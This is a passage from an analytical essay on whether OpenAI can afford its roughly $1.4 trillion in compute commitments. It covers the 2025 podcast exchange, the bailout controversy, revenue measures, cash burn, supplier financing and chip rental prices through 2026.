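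David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and a host of All-In, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that if one of the five major developers of leading models failed, the others would replace it. He thought Friar had been searching for the right word, not asking for a bailout. But he said people had connected her remark with Altman's "prickliness" on BG2 and concluded that OpenAI was insolvent and wanted rescuing. In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) saw no parallel with the banks because failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley.

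### Altman's second answer

Altman published a long post on X on 6 November, mainly to respond to the trouble over Friar's remark, but he also gave a much better answer to Gerstner's question. He wrote that OpenAI expected to end the year "above $20 billion in annualized revenue run rate" and to reach hundreds of billions by 2030 (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*), and that it was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years.

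Spread over the four or five years that Gerstner had mentioned, $1.4 trillion comes to between $280 billion and $350 billion a year. Over eight years it averages $175 billion, which is still almost nine times the revenue rate Altman was announcing. He could have reduced the apparent annual figure by up to half if he had mentioned the eight-year period on the podcast.

The $20 billion figure is annualised revenue, which is December's sales of about $1.7 billion multiplied by twelve. Gerstner's $13 billion was revenue for the whole of 2025. According to All-In, Friar had said that week that OpenAI was on pace for that amount. Both figures could be right because OpenAI was growing so fast.

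Altman wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he added. He thought governments could build and own a national reserve of computing power for their own benefit, and he said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. He also repeated his argument from the podcast that having too little compute was a bigger and more likely danger for OpenAI than having too much.

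The next day Trump administration officials ruled out a backstop for AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). But Altman's denial covered only OpenAI's own data centres. The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) objected that guarantees for the whole sector would still shift risk to the public, and a dominant company like OpenAI would gain the most.

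### How people recalled it in 2026

Senator Elizabeth Warren took up that objection in a letter to Altman on 28 January 2026. Warren (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had written to the White House on 27 October 2025, four days before the podcast came out. The company had asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit to AI data centres and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers, including makers of power grid equipment. She argued that OpenAI would benefit from that kind of help and that Altman's post did not reject it.

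Warren cited a TechCrunch article headlined "Sam Altman says 'enough' to questions about OpenAI's revenue", along with a Wall Street Journal report, as evidence that OpenAI claimed to be on a path to profit. Altman did not say this in the exchange. Her letter also asked for details he had left out: OpenAI's projected revenue for each year to 2032, where the money would come from, how the company would finance the next twelve months of commitments, and what it would do if its models stopped improving.

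Investors had continued to put money into OpenAI. About four months after the podcast, Cory Weinberg of The Information called Altman's offer to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares a "soundbyte heard round the world" and wrote that Altman "seems to have found plenty of buyers". Amazon's planned investment that February was more useful to OpenAI than a sale of Gerstner's shares would have been, because the money would go to the company.

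## Could OpenAI afford the computing it had promised to buy?

OpenAI could not pay for $1.4 trillion of compute out of its revenue in October 2025, and it still couldn't in December 2026. It kept up with its bills because investors, including some of its suppliers, covered the difference. Revenue grew steeply until the autumn of 2026, as Altman had said it would, and then stalled while spending far exceeded forecasts.

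### What the $1.4 trillion was

On a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at 30 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which would cost $1.4 trillion, according to techpartner.news' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, and one gigawatt would supply nearly a million homes, as Fortune (2025) explained. OpenAI's commitment works out at about $47 billion per gigawatt. Altman also hoped to add a gigawatt every week one day, at about $20 billion each, but said "we're not committed to this yet", as quoted in Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*.

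Gerstner's breakdown on the podcast was rough. His three sums came to $1.05 trillion, which left $350 billion unexplained, and he said "million" instead of "billion" for the first two. They also differ from what the companies had announced or the press had reported by then:

| Supplier | Gerstner's figure | Announced or reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $500 billion | Letter of intent for 10 gigawatts of systems, with Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI |
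| Oracle | $300 billion, together with AMD | About $300 billion over roughly five years for Oracle alone |
| AMD | Included with Oracle | 6 gigawatts of chips at no stated total price, with OpenAI able to earn about 10 percent of AMD's shares |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | $250 billion of Azure services |
| Broadcom | Not mentioned | 10 gigawatts of custom chips at no stated price |

The $500 billion for Nvidia is roughly what ten gigawatts would cost to build, including the buildings and other suppliers' equipment. Adding it to Oracle's $300 billion could count some capacity twice, because Oracle fills data centres with Nvidia's chips and rents them to OpenAI.

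Only the Oracle and Microsoft deals had both a contract and a known price. Together they were worth $550 billion, or 39 percent of the total. OpenAI could still change its plans for most of the rest. Nvidia's letter of intent did not oblige it to invest the full $100 billion, and in February 2026 Nvidia was close to finalising a $30 billion investment, according to CGTN's *OpenAI sees $600 billion in compute spending through 2030* (2026).

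### What the total required

The total was about 108 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion. How hard it would be to pay depends on the payment period, which Gerstner put at four or five years and Altman put at eight a week later. The table assumes equal annual bills, revenue that grows at a constant rate from $13 billion, and that OpenAI spends all its revenue on compute.

| | Five years (2026–2030) | Eight years (2026–2033) |
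|---|---|---|
| Bill per year | $280 billion | $175 billion |
| Yearly growth needed for revenue to total $1.4 trillion | 128 percent | 59 percent |
| Revenue in the final year | $800 billion | $530 billion |
| Shortfall before revenue catches up | $590 billion | $550 billion |

The longer schedule more than halves the growth rate OpenAI needs, but it hardly reduces the early shortfall. Even if OpenAI hit its growth target every year, it would have to find more than half a trillion dollars elsewhere, because it would have to pay the bills before it earned the revenue to cover them.

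OpenAI's bills are smaller at first and rise as data centres open, which reduces the shortfall. Partners also borrow to build the data centres and recover the cost through rent. But OpenAI also has to pay its staff and give Microsoft a share of its revenue, so it can't spend all its money on computing.

### Was revenue "well more" than $13 billion?

Gerstner's number was right. A source told Reuters, in a report carried by CGTN, that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13 billion, against its own projection of $10 billion. Altman's claim of "well more" was true only of annualised revenue.

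OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $15 billion when Altman spoke, judging by a later figure. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, about 2.6 times the figure a year earlier, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). That puts revenue for the third quarter of 2025 at about $3.8 billion. The annualised figure had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. Gerstner had asked about revenue "in 2025", so his number was accurate, and Altman corrected it by switching to a different measure without saying so.

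The choice of measure caused more trouble in 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue figure combines subscription revenue with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), so it is partly a forecast. In October OpenAI reported about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Four times the third quarter's actual revenue is $40 billion, although fast growth during the quarter could explain the difference.

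### How the total changed

In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a new target of about $600 billion in compute spending through 2030. Comparing this with the earlier $1.4 trillion plan overstates the cut, because that plan covered eight years rather than five. At an even pace, five years of the earlier plan would cost $875 billion, so the cut was about a third, or less if OpenAI had always meant to spend more in the later years.

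OpenAI's figure rose again in July, when its presentation for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion through 2030, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). That is almost exactly the pace Altman had described in November 2025. Stan warned that the July figure may include infrastructure that the February one left out, so part of the increase may come from a change in definition. In December, Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) put OpenAI's computing commitments through 2030 at $750 billion.

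### Would more compute pay for itself?

Altman said on the podcast that OpenAI had increased its compute about tenfold over the past year, but its revenue rose only about 3.5 times, from a reported $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13 billion in 2025. This counts against his belief that ten times the compute might bring nearly ten times the revenue, though the comparison is a little unfair to him because OpenAI uses much of its compute to train models that earn money later.

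He also conceded that a model's intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. By that rule, going from 10 units of compute to 100 brings the same improvement as going from 1 to 10 but costs ten times as much. Spending on larger models therefore pays off only if customers value each improvement far more than the last. Altman said he would bet that customers would pay much more for models that could cure cancer or discover new physics, but added that "we don't know yet".

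OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its internal target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, took these figures from a Wall Street Journal report that attributed the stagnation partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model. Extra compute brings in revenue when customers are waiting for it, as Altman said they were in 2025, but doesn't help much when they prefer a competitor's product. OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

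Altman then said that if the price of a unit of intelligence fell by a factor of a hundred, usage would rise by much more than a factor of a hundred. Revenue is price multiplied by usage, so after such a price drop, revenue would grow by half if usage rose by a factor of 150, but would halve if usage rose by a factor of only 50. Nadella mentioned the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. Neither man offered evidence that demand for AI would respond as strongly as Altman expected.

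OpenAI's results for the third quarter of 2026 fit his claim. The company cut prices aggressively and its revenue still grew by nearly 50 percent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But it also released better models around the same time, so the price cuts may explain only part of the growth. Cheaper AI also raises demand for the whole industry, and the new customers could go to Anthropic or Google while OpenAI still has to pay its own bills.

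### Could a share sale fill the gap?

Gerstner suggested that OpenAI could go public once it had $100 billion in revenue. At ten times revenue, it would be worth $1 trillion, and selling 10 to 20 percent of the company would raise $100 billion to $200 billion. On the eight-year schedule, that money would pay for only 7 to 14 months of compute.

Investors absorbed a sale of about this size when Anthropic listed in November 2026. Anthropic raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore, while *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) put the amount at more than $100 billion. Anthropic therefore sold around 5 to 7 percent of the company, a smaller share than Gerstner had in mind for OpenAI.

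Altman told Gerstner that OpenAI had no date in mind for going public, and dismissed a Reuters report that it might do so in late 2026 or 2027. By June 2026 the company was preparing to list at a target valuation of $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI has since postponed the listing until 2027.

### "How about 27?"

OpenAI still expects to reach $100 billion of revenue in 2027, the year Altman gave Gerstner. Dina reported that the company expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. On these figures, revenue grew about 170 percent in 2026, faster than either schedule in the table above requires.

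The forecast for 2027 is much harder to believe after the flat autumn. Annualised revenue of $50 billion is about $4.2 billion a month. To reach $105 billion over the year, OpenAI would have to increase sales from that level by about 11 percent every month, ending 2027 with annualised revenue of about $175 billion. It grew faster than that between the second and third quarters of 2026, but then hardly grew for two months. The forecast is possible, but OpenAI would have to come close to matching the growth of its best recent quarter four times in a row.

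### What OpenAI has been losing

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, nearly three dollars for every dollar of revenue, according to Stan. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, but revenue grew faster, so the loss on each dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The third-quarter figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock compensation, which brings the loss to the roughly $13.5 billion that the Financial Times reported.

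Whether OpenAI can pay its bills depends on its cash burn, the amount by which its cash spending exceeds the cash it takes in. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). A source told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is all cash, it would last about three years at this rate.

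The years after 2027 look more expensive. In July OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Subtracting $45 billion for 2026 leaves $233 billion, about $100 billion more than it now holds. A share sale on the scale Gerstner described could fill that gap, but only if OpenAI's other forecasts hold. The July projection assumed revenue of $350 billion in 2030. In February, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) had reported a figure of more than $280 billion. OpenAI raised its compute budget over the same months. If the revenue doesn't come, it will still owe whatever it has promised under fixed contracts.

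### What Microsoft's accounts show

Most figures about OpenAI's finances come from leaks, but Microsoft has to publish its accounts. It disclosed $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. For the next quarter, dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reported about $10 billion, or about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue.

OpenAI's own revenue in those three months was also $10 billion. Microsoft alone therefore billed it about as much as it earned from all its customers, and OpenAI still had to pay Oracle, its staff and everyone else. Microsoft's figure probably includes the revenue share as well as cloud services, so the compute bill alone would be somewhat lower. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would take more than six years to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, so the commitment was large but not absurd compared with what it was already paying.

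### Suppliers that finance their customer

Gerstner asked Nadella about circular deals, in which a supplier gives money or shares to a customer that then buys its products. Nvidia, for example, can invest in OpenAI, which spends the money on computers with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then reports sales that it partly funded. Both companies do well as long as OpenAI's customers keep spending more, but if they stop, Nvidia loses future orders and its stake in OpenAI loses value at the same time.

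Nadella replied that suppliers had always financed customers, though some of the new deals took "exotic forms" that investors needed to examine. He thought such deals would work "as long as there is demand for the final output", and so far there had been. He said Microsoft had not had to make any such deals, but the arrangement he described, in which it took a stake in OpenAI in return for compute, was much the same. He added that Microsoft had not booked its $13.5 billion investment as revenue.

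OpenAI came to depend more on this kind of money in 2026. In February it was seeking more than $100 billion, most of which would have come from Nvidia ($30 billion) and Amazon (a planned $50 billion). By the autumn, other investors were harder to persuade. OpenAI had completed only the first $11 billion of a new round by November. In December it was still trying to close the round at $20 billion, after cutting the target and giving investors more time. The round valued the company at $1.25 trillion, but two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list for less, according to Dina. Borrowing is also expensive, because OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies.

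### Was compute still scarce?

Nadella said on the podcast that he was short of electricity and buildings, not chips, so chips could end up in storage. "I don't have warm shells to plug into," he said, meaning data centres with power ready for the equipment.

Microsoft had also declined to meet some of OpenAI's demand. Nadella gave the example of a dedicated data centre of several gigawatts, built in one place for training. He said that made sense for OpenAI, but Azure needed computers that it could spread around the world, use for many kinds of work and replace as new chips came out. He also didn't want to rely too much on one customer. OpenAI was free to buy the rest elsewhere, so other suppliers took on a risk that Microsoft, which knew OpenAI's business better than they did, had chosen to limit.

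Altman expected gluts of compute at "probably several points along the way", because of human psychology and bubbles, a complicated supply chain and sudden changes in technology. He said the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about fortyfold a year, which he called "a very scary exponent" for anyone building data centres. This complicates his argument about price, because the falling costs that attract new users also make existing contracts look expensive.

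Signs of a surplus appeared about a year later. Rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips on multi-year contracts fell by 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which cited The Information. New American export controls had left more chips in the domestic market, while financing costs and delays in building data centres had cooled demand. Those delays fit Nadella's warning that chips can be plentiful because there is nowhere to plug them in. Brokers also said some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

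The surplus had not reached the whole market. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12, but Musk said prices were still rising for the large clusters used to train leading models. Azure's revenue grew 48 percent in the September quarter, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026), so customers were still buying a great deal of computing power.

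Lower rents would make compute cheaper for OpenAI when it places new orders, but they could hurt it where it has already fixed the price. If it had agreed to pay $100 billion for capacity before rents fell 30 to 40 percent, a competitor could rent the same capacity for $60 billion to $70 billion and charge customers less. Rents have been falling for only a few weeks, partly because of a change in export rules, so this is not yet the glut that Altman predicted.
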